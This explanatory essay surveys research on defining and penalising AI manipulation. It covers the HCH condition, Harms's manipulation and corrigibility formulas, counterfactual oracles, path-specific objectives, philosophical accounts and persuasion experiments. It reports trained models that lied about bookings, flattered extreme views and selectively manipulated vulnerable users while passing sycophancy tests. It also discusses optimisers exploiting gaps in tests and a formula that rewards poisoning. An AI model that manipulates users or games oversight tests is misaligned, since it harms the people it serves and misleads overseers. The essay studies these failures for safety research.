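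Williams and colleagues saw this happen in training. Their models learned to encourage harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, to flatter extreme political views and to lie about bookings. Yet the models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores without reducing the harmful behaviour by much. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left the trained model with subtler forms of manipulation. The results show that a model can learn to manipulate in ways the tests miss without planning to. They don't show how often this happens in commercial products, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble.

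A test can also miss manipulation because of which people it samples. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else. A random sample of 50 users would include none of the vulnerable ones about 36% of the time. The HCH condition helps here because it compares each person with their own baseline, so harm to one user isn't averaged out by 49 unaffected ones. But developers who checked the method on a small group of volunteers could still easily approve a system that manipulates the most vulnerable users.

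Adding questions helps, although averaging over a longer list gives each answer less weight, as it did in the valve example. Keeping the questions secret works when people run the test from outside, but not when the AI has to calculate the penalty for its own plans, because it then needs to know the questions, or at least the distribution they come from.

Lindner and colleagues mention that designers could treat a high impact score as a sign that they should give feedback, instead of subtracting the score from the AI's objective. An AI that gains nothing from a low score has no direct reason to look for gaps in the test. But if the designers kept retraining the AI until it stopped getting high scores, they would still be selecting for plans that the test misses, only more slowly.

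### Which problems would remain without HCH?

The comparison could use a simulated hour, a questionnaire or any other measure of influence instead of HCH. That would remove the risk that a text spreads through the tree, and the risk that both HCHs recover from a trick that still fools the engineer. But it would also remove HCH's ability to analyze a persuasive text piece by piece.

The other problems would affect any penalty on influence. A distance between people's answers or between states of the world doesn't account for how much is at stake, a measure taken only at the end misses what happened in between, and an optimiser can look for gaps in any finite set of measurements. The problem with x arises only when a measure exempts information. Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption also had this problem, though it didn't use HCH.

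## Would a different definition of harmless influence work better?

Orthonormal's test needs somebody to choose x, the statement that an action may convey, but two other approaches don't. The first compares what a person cares about, instead of everything they might say, so most facts are allowed without anyone listing them. The second aims to build an AI that has nothing to gain by changing the person, instead of measuring its effect on them.

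### Comparing values instead of answers

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, published a measure of the first kind in 2024. It was part of a plan for an AI whose only goal is *corrigibility*, which roughly means keeping the people it serves able to correct it. Such an AI must not manipulate those people, so Harms needed a formula for manipulation:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

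Here π is the AI's policy and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. V is the person's values, meaning what they care about for its own sake. P(V | π) is the *value distribution*, the probabilities an observer gives to the values the person might have if the AI follows π. The term sim is the similarity of the value distributions under π and π₀, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they overlap less. One version Harms suggests is e⁻ᴰ, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

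Suppose the probability that an engineer cares deeply about the suffering of pigs is 0.2 if the AI does nothing and 0.5 if the AI talks to them about ethics. The similarity is then 0.8. If the engineer has lost no power, the manipulation score is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. A philosophy lesson and brainwashing would get the same score if both raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

Empowerment is the change in a person's power compared with the null policy. Harms measures power by how much better things turn out, by the person's own values, when they act on those values than when they act on values picked at random. In his example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. Orders based on random tastes would give her 13.3, so her power is about 31.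 If the servants never make mistakes, her power rises to about 57. But if they ignore her orders and read her favourite from her body language, her power falls to zero, even though she always gets pizza.

A simple made-up case shows how the two terms combine. An engineer has one button that stops the line and another that keeps it running, and is equally likely to want either result. Getting the result they want is worth 1, and getting the other is worth 0. With correct labels, the engineer always gets 1, while someone acting on random wishes would average 0.5, so the engineer's power is 0.5. If the AI convinces the engineer that the labels are swapped, the engineer always gets 0. Their power falls to −0.5, so the lie's empowerment is −1. A threat that makes the engineer stop the line whatever they want reduces their power to 0, so its empowerment is −0.5.

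| What the AI does | Empowerment | Similarity | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a cracked valve | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teaches philosophy | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Brainwashes the engineer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Threatens the engineer | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lies about the buttons | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lies and brainwashes | −1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The measure handles the report, the threat and the lie well without anyone having to write down a permitted statement. It needs the similarity term because brainwashing may leave a person's power unchanged. For example, a brainwashed queen whose servants obey her is as powerful as before.

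Harms called the similarity term a bad choice, because it discourages an AI from helping people change their values in ways they would welcome on reflection. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thought the problem was worse, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the measure protects people's values, not their plans. An AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then added a note that the objection might be overstated.

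This distinction allows the valve report, but it isn't always so clear. If an engineer learns how intelligent pigs are and stops eating bacon, the lesson may have changed their values or given them information relevant to values they already had. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that it is hard to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, and that an AI may not represent the two separately. An AI under Harms's penalty would do best by classifying as many of its effects as possible as changes in belief.

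### When somebody else is the manipulator

Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment, pointed out that this AI couldn't protect people from other manipulators, possibly even if they asked for protection. The AI has to keep people's values close to what they would have been if it had done nothing, including any changes a propagandist would have made.

Suppose a propaganda campaign would raise the probability that the engineer holds some value from 0.2 to 0.5. If the AI blocks the campaign, the probability stays at 0.2, but the baseline is now 0.5. The similarity is about 0.82, and the AI gets a manipulation score of 0.21, whereas it would get zero if it let the campaign run.

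Harms agreed and said it was even worse. The AI couldn't let people protect themselves with general tools it had given them, such as a fortress, and in the extreme case it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so. He had already noticed a related problem that arises over longer periods. If an AI did nothing, people would probably switch it off and build another. If the second AI would have changed their values, the first has a reason to make the same changes itself.

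His remedy was to base the baseline on a very short period of inaction. Every minute, the AI would toss a quantum coin that gave it a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for that minute. The baseline is what the person's values would be if the AI had just frozen. A minute's inaction hardly changes anyone's values, so the baseline is roughly what the person values now. An AI that builds a fortress on request therefore gets almost no penalty.

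This is close to the stepwise baseline used for side effects, and slow persuasion gets past it in the same way. If the AI moves the engineer from 0.2 to 0.5 in 300 steps of 0.001, each compared with a one-minute freeze, the manipulation scores add up to about 0.0007. Making the same change all at once scores 0.25. Harms suggested adding a penalty that also covers the person's past and future values, but he didn't work out the details.

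The HCH condition also penalises the AI for protecting the engineer if the designers copy the engineer too late. If they do so a week after the AI blocks the campaign, the baseline engineer has heard a week of propaganda and the protected one hasn't, so the AI fails the condition.

A commenter suggested comparing the AI's plan with other ordinary ways of carrying out the same instruction, instead of with doing nothing. Someone who asks for a philosophy lesson has accepted the amount of influence that such lessons usually have. The AI should then avoid lessons that change the person much more than usual, and lessons contrived to change nothing. Harms thought this might work, but worried that an AI could use its permitted amount of influence to brainwash its user for a propagandist who pays AIs to do so. He and the commenter agreed that both the kind and the amount of influence would have to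 be ordinary. That seems more promising than a fixed penalty on change, though someone still has to decide which ways of teaching philosophy count as ordinary.

### A minus sign that rewards ruin

About a year later, Harms found a much more serious flaw in a different part of the formalism. He had proposed that the AI should maximise

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Since empowerment depends on power, the AI gains by making people powerful in Harms's sense. But Harms defines power as a difference between two terms, so the AI can increase it by making the subtracted term smaller.

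Suppose a diner is equally likely to love pizza or cake. The favourite is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and poison is worth −100 to everyone. The waiter is an AI that knows what the diner really likes. Harms's formula uses two randomly drawn sets of tastes, v and v′, and scores both of its terms by v. In both terms the diner's real tastes are v′, but the diner orders according to v in the first term and according to v′ in the subtracted one.

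An obedient waiter brings whatever the diner orders. When v and v′ differ, the first term is 1 and the subtracted term is 0. When they are the same, the terms cancel. Each case happens half the time, so the diner's power is 0.5.

Another waiter brings the order only when it doesn't match the diner's real tastes, and otherwise brings poison. When v and v′ differ, the first term is still 1, but the subtracted term is −100, so the difference is 101. When they are the same, both terms are −100 and again cancel. The diner's power is 50.5, about a hundred times as much as with the obedient waiter. But nearly all real diners get poison, because they nearly always order what they like.

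Harms concluded that an AI maximising his formula would try to ruin the universe by the standards of most possible values, and recommended keeping the formalism only as a cautionary tale. Dropping the subtracted term would fix the restaurant example, where the obedient waiter would then score 1 and the poisoner −49.5. He considered this but feared that an AI with unclear instructions would fall back on what most possible values have in common, which might include gathering power. He had found the flaw while working through a toy problem at someone's request, and none of the researchers who read the original seemed to have noticed it.

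The similarity term doesn't cause this flaw, and the waiter would still prefer poison even if that term were perfect. Nor would a perfect definition of power fix the similarity term's problems, since the philosophy lesson would still score 0.25 and the AI would still have to let the propagandist through. The manipulation score on its own doesn't reward the poisoner, because it ignores any empowerment above zero. Used as a penalty, it just wouldn't penalize the poisoning, whereas the corrigibility score makes poisoning the goal.

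Orthonormal's test checks only whether two sets of answers match. It has no term that improves as people's lives get worse, so it gives an AI no reason to harm anyone, although it may not detect harm that the AI does cause.

### Answers that nobody reads

The second approach starts from the AI's reasons for influencing people. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a way to find those reasons by drawing the AI's situation. A *causal influence diagram* has one node for the AI's decision, another for its score and others for whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to effects. For the adviser at the chemical plant, the arrows run

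message → engineer's belief → shutdown → score

An AI may have an incentive to control anything on a path from its decision to its score, which researchers call an *instrumental control incentive*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome. Designers can therefore keep an AI from intentionally influencing the engineer's belief by cutting the path either between the decision and the belief or between the belief and the score.

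Everitt and colleagues apply this to a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction true. This gives the system an incentive to choose answers that come true because people read them.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a *counterfactual oracle*. After someone asks a question, a weighted coin decides whether people read the answer. On heads, people read it and the system's reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with the facts and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system can't increase its reward by influencing readers, because the outcome affects the reward only when nobody reads the answer.

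Suppose the plant's managers ask whether the line will stop by midnight, and the line stops with probability 0.95 if they read "yes", 0.30 if they read "no", and 0.40 if they read nothing.

| Answer | Expected reward if people always read it | Expected reward if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.20 |

An ordinary system outputs "yes" and so causes the shutdown it predicted, while the counterfactual oracle outputs "no", which is the better prediction of what would happen without its influence. Adding a threat or flattery wouldn't increase the oracle's reward, because readers never affect that reward.

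The managers can still learn something useful by asking which valve will fail this week if nobody reads the answer. But if the coin comes up tails one time in a hundred, one warning in a hundred goes unread and the valve fails. The result of the coin flip must also be hidden from the system, because the system has no incentive to answer correctly on heads. And the method only works for questions whose answers someone can check later, which rules out most advice and all explanation.

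### Incentive, intent and covertness

Having a reason to influence someone isn't the same as manipulating them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reviews earlier definitions and finds that they draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm in different combinations. It explains why each of these is hard to use, and it doesn't combine them into a single definition.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Such an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, and a system with the incentive may never learn to act on it.

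A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. One test is whether the system had other options and whether, according to its own model of the world, the action it took was at least as good as the others. But researchers often can't read a system's model of the world, and some systems have no explicit one.

Influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how the AI is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people what they know, but the question may suggest the answer, and even a system's designers may not understand how it affects its users.

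Adding harm to the definition would be contentious because people disagree about whether manipulation has to be harmful. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registration by exploiting people's inertia. Some people would call this a beneficial manipulation, and others would call it a harm to autonomy.

An adviser that earns points for a shutdown has an incentive to send the honest valve report, and it may well intend the report to influence the engineer. So incentive and intent don't distinguish the report from the lie about a gas leak. Covertness does, because the engineer can see the report's purpose but not the lie's. But an open threat isn't covert, so some philosophers class threats as coercion rather than manipulation. A rule against covert influence would need a second rule for threats, while orthonormal's test doesn't need one.

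### Ignoring one channel

A counterfactual oracle removes the AI's motive to influence readers by keeping its answers away from them. Designers can instead let people read everything and change how the AI evaluates its options. Jessica Taylor described a general version of this approach in 2016, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, based on an idea by Chris Olah. The AI chooses an action to get a good outcome C, but ignores any effect the action has through a channel B. For the adviser, B could be the engineer's beliefs.

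The calculation uses two copies of the AI's choice. If d is the AI's usual way of choosing actions and d′ is an alternative under consideration, then

score of d′ = expected value of C, with B as d would leave it and everything else as d′ would leave it

The AI settles on a d that it can't improve by this standard. A solution always exists if the AI can choose at random, but it may be strange.

In Taylor's example, an AI can shut itself down, press its own shutdown button, make ten paperclips (after which people press the button), or destroy the button and make nine paperclips. If nobody presses the button, the AI's score is the number of paperclips. If the button is pressed, the AI gets 10 for shutting itself down, 5 for pressing the button itself and 0 for making paperclips. The AI has to ignore its influence on the button. Its only stable choice is to toss a fair coin to decide between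 shutting down and making ten paperclips. It then treats the chance of the button being pressed as 50% whatever it does, so it values each of those two options at 5, destroying the button at 4.5 and pressing it at 2.5. The AI neither presses nor destroys the button, as intended, but few designers would want it to decide by coin toss.

A commenter found that this AI also ignores evidence about the channel. Suppose the AI can see a coin that determines whether people will press the button. The right product is paperclips if they will and staples if they won't. The AI ought to use the coin to decide, but its calculation uses the overall probability of a press, so it always makes whichever product is worth more. An adviser built the same way might ignore clear signs of what the engineer already believes. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests treating the channel as independent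 of the AI's action, but someone then has to supply the channel's probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into the path-specific objectives that would leave the adviser indifferent between an honest report and silence. Their AI forecasts the protected part of the world from its current state, so the AI can respond to changes that have already happened. They suggest making the forecast by assuming that a trusted policy is in charge, by using a rule for how the protected part normally changes, or by assuming that it stays as it is.

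In their simplest test, a person blocks the short route to an ice cream. The AI can take the long route for a reward of 1, or push the person into the river and take the short route for a reward of 10. An ordinary AI pushes the person. The path-specific AI evaluates its plans as if the person will still be on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person does end up in the river, even because the AI pushed them by accident, the AI takes the short route. Such an adviser wouldn't try to mislead the engineer, but if it did so by accident, it could use the mistake and would have no reason to correct it.

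### Influence without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues tested how much a path-specific AI still changes people. They simulated recommender systems that chose among ten types of article for users who grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. The researchers say that proving this kind of unmotivated influence is harmless in a real setting is an open problem.

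The method works as intended in some cases. A commenter on a related post imagined a website that suggests up to five posts in a row, stopping when the user doesn't click on one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if they do, they become obsessed with pandas and click on all the rest. An ordinary system suggests pandas, because panda posts earn an average of 2.0 clicks and cat posts earn 0.97. A system that ignores changes in the user's opinions suggests cats, because it calculates only 0.66 clicks for pandas.

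A related post, *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), describes a case where the method can fail completely. To get new players to buy expensive weapons, a mobile game matches them against a strong opponent who carries one. The designers tell the AI to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. This works if the expensive weapon is just a flashier sword.

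If it is a mace, though, the player also learns how to fight with maces. The new skill and the new opinion always appear together, so the AI's data fit equally well with the theory that opinions drive purchases and the theory that skills do. If the AI adopts the skills theory, holding opinions fixed makes no difference, and it keeps promoting the mace.

The researchers behind the diagrams regarded such influence as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman thought it was more dangerous, because the AI can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. They seem to be right about advisers, since a message that teaches the engineer something nearly always changes several beliefs at once.

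### Does a good teacher have to care what people conclude?

Byrnes likes the idea of an AI that provides relevant information and is indifferent to what people end up wanting, and thinks it fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well. But Byrnes objects that such an AI would be bad at explaining things. To teach someone a new and unintuitive idea, it has to notice where they are confused and look for a clearer explanation. That means planning to change their beliefs, which are entangled with their desires. Byrnes wants AI to explain difficult truths about AI safety, and expects an indifferent AI to produce useless or incomprehensible text.

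The problem arises even in the plant example. Suppose the adviser reports that valve 7 is cracked and the engineer starts to isolate valve 1. An adviser that evaluates its messages as if they didn't affect the engineer's beliefs gains nothing by pointing out the mistake.

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for a particular conclusion. If someone understood a powerful argument but dismissed it because of a prejudice, the AI would not try to change their mind. This approach suits a disputed question, such as whether to replace all the valves this year. It helps less with the cracked valve, since an engineer who understands the readings can hardly avoid concluding that the valve is cracked. The AI could still steer people by choosing which arguments to explain, unless somebody else made that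 choice.

Another commenter proposed that an AI influence beliefs only in permitted ways, without considering anything beyond the question asked. An AI helping to write rules for other AIs, for example, could help people understand the considerations but would ignore what their beliefs might lead to later. If it thought the usual reading of a rule might turn out badly, it should say so in a note rather than quietly frame the discussion to get a different rule. The commenter accepted that the AI's help would be somewhat worse but thought it would still be very valuable.

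For the adviser, this could mean rewarding it for how accurate the engineer's belief about the valve is just after the message, and not for the shutdown. It would then correct the mix-up between valves 1 and 7, and it would gain nothing by threatening the engineer's job. But whoever gives the reward has to know the truth about the valve, and a lie that happened to lead the engineer to the right belief would get the same reward as an honest report. More generally, Byrnes doubts that there is a precise definition of manipulation that would help here.

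### Where the definitions disagree

The table compares three approaches: Harms's manipulation score, a path-specific AI that ignores its effects on beliefs and values, and the HCH condition, where x is "the valve is cracked".

| Case | Harms's score | Path-specific AI | HCH condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report that also mentions a second fault | Allows | Allows, but gives no reason to send it | Forbids |
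| Honest report sent because a shutdown earns points | Allows | Removes the reason | Allows |
| Report that misleads the engineer by accident | Penalises if the engineer loses power | Allows | Forbids |
| Report with a moving story that changes the engineer's values | Penalises | Allows as a side effect | Forbids |

The second fault shows the main advantage of not using x. Harms's score lets an adviser report things nobody foresaw, such as the strange smell in the canteen, because learning about them doesn't change what the engineer values.

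The last row changes if the designers include the moving story in x, because the HCH condition allows any effect that x itself has. Harms's score penalises the change in values whatever caused it, which protects the engineer from a slanted story but also penalises a change caused by a good book.

Designers could get some of the benefits of both by applying the HCH condition to a path-specific AI. Such an AI has no incentive to search for gaps in the test questions, but it may still influence people by accident. Designers would also have to give it a reason to send the honest report, and any reward for informing the engineer restores its incentive to influence what the engineer believes.

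## Is there a real line between informing and manipulating?

The HCH condition, Harms's score and the path-specific designs all try to separate what a message tells someone from whatever else it does to them. Philosophers who have looked for a general line between informing and manipulating haven't agreed on one, and some researchers doubt that it exists. The valve example is an easy case, because a crack in a valve has nothing to do with a threat to someone's job.

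### Four places to draw the line

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising (as people imagine it working) and little else, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip can still think it over. An influential looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This leaves out open tactics that seem manipulative. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, for buyers who know exactly what the agent is doing. A still looser definition, covering any influence that isn't rational, would make it manipulative to dress up for a job interview.

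Another approach treats manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt or fear out of proportion to the danger. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello, and an adviser that lied about a gas leak would do it to the engineer. However, nagging and peer pressure can manipulate people without tricking them. Versions that depend on the influencer's intentions also suit AI poorly. In one of Klenk's examples, someone uses software that tests several web designs and automatically keeps the most effective one. If that design makes a subscription very hard to cancel, it traps customers although nobody meant to trick them.

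Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. For example, a doctor might make it clear that they'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it to stay on good terms. But this view doesn't cover pure misdirection, which puts no pressure on anyone, and most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake: trickery causes a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment. But it isn't obvious that pressure always works that way. A parent who buys the phone to end the nagging may have sensibly decided that giving in was worth it for the peace.

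Under Klenk's own definition, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to show the person reasons. This covers software without intentions, such as a recommender that selects whatever keeps people watching. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) discusses a hard case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because that seems the best way to win. Klenk thinks the politician still manipulates the voters, even if they hear only good reasons. By the same definition, an adviser that reports a crack only because a shutdown earns it points is also manipulative. Klenk concedes that the definition risks classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

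Applied to the valve example, the four accounts give different verdicts:

| Message | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, sent only because a shutdown earns points | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lie about a gas leak | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open threat to the engineer's job | No | No | Yes, unless it amounts to coercion | Yes |
| "10% chance of bursting" instead of "90% chance of holding", to help the engineer see a real danger | Yes | No | No | No |

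No message counts as manipulation on all four accounts, not even the lie.

The honest report satisfies the HCH condition whatever the adviser's motive, because the condition depends only on the report's effect on the engineer. Reading the message wouldn't reveal the motive either. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. That comparison could supply the missing x in orthonormal's test. The designers would set x to whatever an adviser would send if it cared only about showing the engineer the reasons. Nobody would then have to list the permitted statements, and a report of an unforeseen fault could pass. But somebody would need a trustworthy model of that ideal adviser. Gorin's politician would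 also pass the comparison if a sincere candidate would have given the same speech.

### Does explaining something also manipulate?

Stuart Armstrong, who helped devise the exemption for messages, has asked whether explanation and manipulation differ in kind. If designers reward an AI for improving people's understanding of their situation, the AI has a reason to aim for a particular state of mind in its listeners, much as a manipulator does. Someone objected that teachers do this too, and seem able to tell whether a student has understood. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so we rely partly on our own values when we call it teaching. People who understand more also tend to become more individualistic and less attached to tradition, which Armstrong welcomed but counted as a change in values. He thought it possible to define explanation,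 but wasn't confident that anyone could define a form of it that involves no manipulation.

Byrnes goes further in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and argues that the ordinary distinction rests on a mistaken picture of free will. In that picture, a person's will starts chains of events and nothing causes the will itself. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed presses it for his own reasons, we trace it back only to Ahmed's will. But Ahmed's reasons have causes too, including his biology, his circumstances and what people have told him. Byrnes thinks that the better an AI can predict Ahmed, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really his.

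Byrnes adds that people choose between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" partly according to whether they approve of the influence. People who learn to influence others well usually call it inspiration or leadership, and one bestseller is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people, but also wanted something else from them, might describe its own behaviour just as favourably.

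The free-will argument seems weaker for beliefs than for values. In one commenter's description of the standard case of manipulation, which doesn't mention free will, the AI communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give a person wrong beliefs, and the person acts on them in a way that serves the AI's preferences. An AI that could predict the engineer perfectly could still tell that a lie about gas fits this description and an honest report doesn't. It could also compute the HCH condition, which compares two predictions and doesn't require an uncaused will. Byrnes's concern that such an AI might not care about the result is a separate problem.

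Changes in values are harder to judge, because no fact about the world shows that a new value is wrong. Harms distinguished plans from values, which weakened Byrnes's claim that true facts change what people want. But in the same exchange, Harms agreed that an AI could warp someone's values by telling them a series of facts, and was worried about it. For example, an AI could warp an engineer's values by telling them carefully chosen true stories about lazy co-workers for a month.

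Another commenter proposed testing whether one can predict how a conversation will end without knowing who the listener is. If an AI is manipulating people into wanting pink ponies, one can predict that any listener will end up wanting them. If it is giving counsel, the outcome depends on what the listener is like. This test works fairly well for questions of taste, but it fails for the cracked valve, because an honest report should lead any competent engineer to the same conclusion.

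### Must the parts of a mind leave each other alone?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offers an argument that there is a real line. A general intelligence plausibly solves hard problems by splitting them up and passing each piece to another instance of the same problem-solver. An instance could often do better on its piece by taking over the instances working on the others. If they all did that, the system would keep losing track of its goals and couldn't solve anything complicated. So any general intelligence built this way must have a way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, which people may already use without knowing.

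HCH has this structure, and an infectious answer that spreads up its tree is an example of the failure Wentworth has in mind.

Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. Someone who needs a wool sweater dry in ten minutes doesn't put it in the dryer on the highest heat, because they still want to look nice that evening. They keep the larger goal at the back of their mind while they think about the smaller one. Wentworth answered that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another commenter thought the puzzle remained even for a mind that does one thing at a time. People set reminders to buy food, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. Something makes them treat the first way of influencing their future selves as acceptable and not even think of the second.

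The argument gives some reason to expect a workable rule, but Wentworth admits that it doesn't show what the rule is. The rule might also not apply to people. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, and the mind can retrain a part that causes trouble. An adviser and an engineer may want different things, and the engineer can't retrain the adviser during a conversation.

The rule might even be crude. One suggestion in the discussion was to give each part of a mind a simplified problem with a limited set of moves. A part that plans a trip to the shop can choose "turn left at the light", but it cannot make the whole mind want only to go to the shop. For an adviser, the equivalent is a fixed list of permitted reports.

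### Asking an idealised version of the person

Another way to separate good influence from bad is by where it leads. Byrnes considers a version in which the baseline is what a person would conclude alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI gives counsel if it moves the person towards those conclusions and manipulates if it moves them away. For example, suppose the engineer now favours replacing all the valves with probability 0.2, and would favour it with probability 0.6 after ideal reflection. A message that raises the probability to 0.5 is counsel, and one that lowers it to 0.1 is manipulation.

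Unlike a penalty on every change in values, this allows a philosophy lesson that the engineer would welcome on reflection. But it depends only on the direction of the change, so a lie or a threat that raised the probability to 0.5 would also count as counsel. Orthonormal's test avoids this problem because it checks whether x accounts for the change, regardless of its direction.

Byrnes thought the idea worth considering but listed several doubts. Reflection may not have a well-defined result, and a person with infinite time might go mad. Even if there were a result, we might not like it, and it's unclear how many people would reach true beliefs by reflecting. An AI that served the imagined person might also resist correction by the real one. Byrnes also had no idea how to train an AI to pursue something so abstract.

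An AI's action also affects which future version of a person does the reflecting, so it is unclear *whose* reflection should count. A commenter sketched, with low confidence, a proposal from the theory team at ARC (the Alignment Research Center) that addresses this. Under the proposal, each action the AI might take leads to a different long-term future self, and the AI may take an action only if those future selves, taken together, approve of it.

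Suppose the AI is deciding whether to show someone an advertisement so persuasive that whoever sees it wants the world filled with paperclips. The future self who saw it would approve, but most of the person's future selves never saw it. When those selves ask an honest AI what that world looks like, they object, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement.

The method is less decisive about gradual changes. Suppose one available experience would make a person care one unit more about cats relative to dogs, and no experience would do the reverse. If half the weight goes to future selves who have the experience and half to those who never do, their combined view shifts by half a unit. Other weights would give a different answer, and the proposal gives no way to determine which weights are right. The commenter recalled that at least one person who worked further on the problem came to think it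 was harder than the original sketch suggested.

### What persuasion experiments can separate

Researchers can't observe ideal reflection, but they can vary how an AI tries to persuade people and see what changes. Akbulut and colleagues, whose study compared AI conversations with one-sided cards, define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They treat this as harmful in itself, even if it fails, so they measure the process and the outcome separately.

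To measure the process, the researchers had another language model check the AI's responses for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. To measure the outcome, they recorded whether people's beliefs moved towards the AI's goal and whether people acted on those beliefs, for example by giving up part of a bonus to support a cause. They call the outcome "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, because good arguments may have caused some of the change.

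The AI was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Telling it to manipulate made no significant difference to outcomes in the policy studies. In finance, the instruction made the AI better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but no better at reversing them. In health, it made the AI better at reversing beliefs. So more manipulation in the process sometimes led to more influence, but often didn't.

Individual cues were just as inconsistent. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons, and they may not be causal, since an AI may resort to fear when it is already failing to persuade someone. Still, they give a designer little reason to expect the most objectionable methods to have the largest effects.

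Larger experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues, and gave the AI one of eight strategies at random. The AI moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two methods from research on persuasion did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their own experiences. Tailoring the conversation to the person added only about 0.4 points.

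This looks encouraging for a measure that exempts information, but "information" here means claims that someone could check, whether or not they are true. About 81% of the AI's claims were accurate overall. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated which combination of model, training and instructions would be most persuasive. It made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false or mostly false claims per conversation, compared with fewer than one in the average conversation.

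The falsehoods don't seem to make the model more persuasive. In one test, the researchers told a model to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness didn't change significantly. They think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed gaps in the evidence on how AI manipulation works and whether AI can induce true and false beliefs equally well. The distinction between informing and manipulating therefore has no agreed empirical basis.

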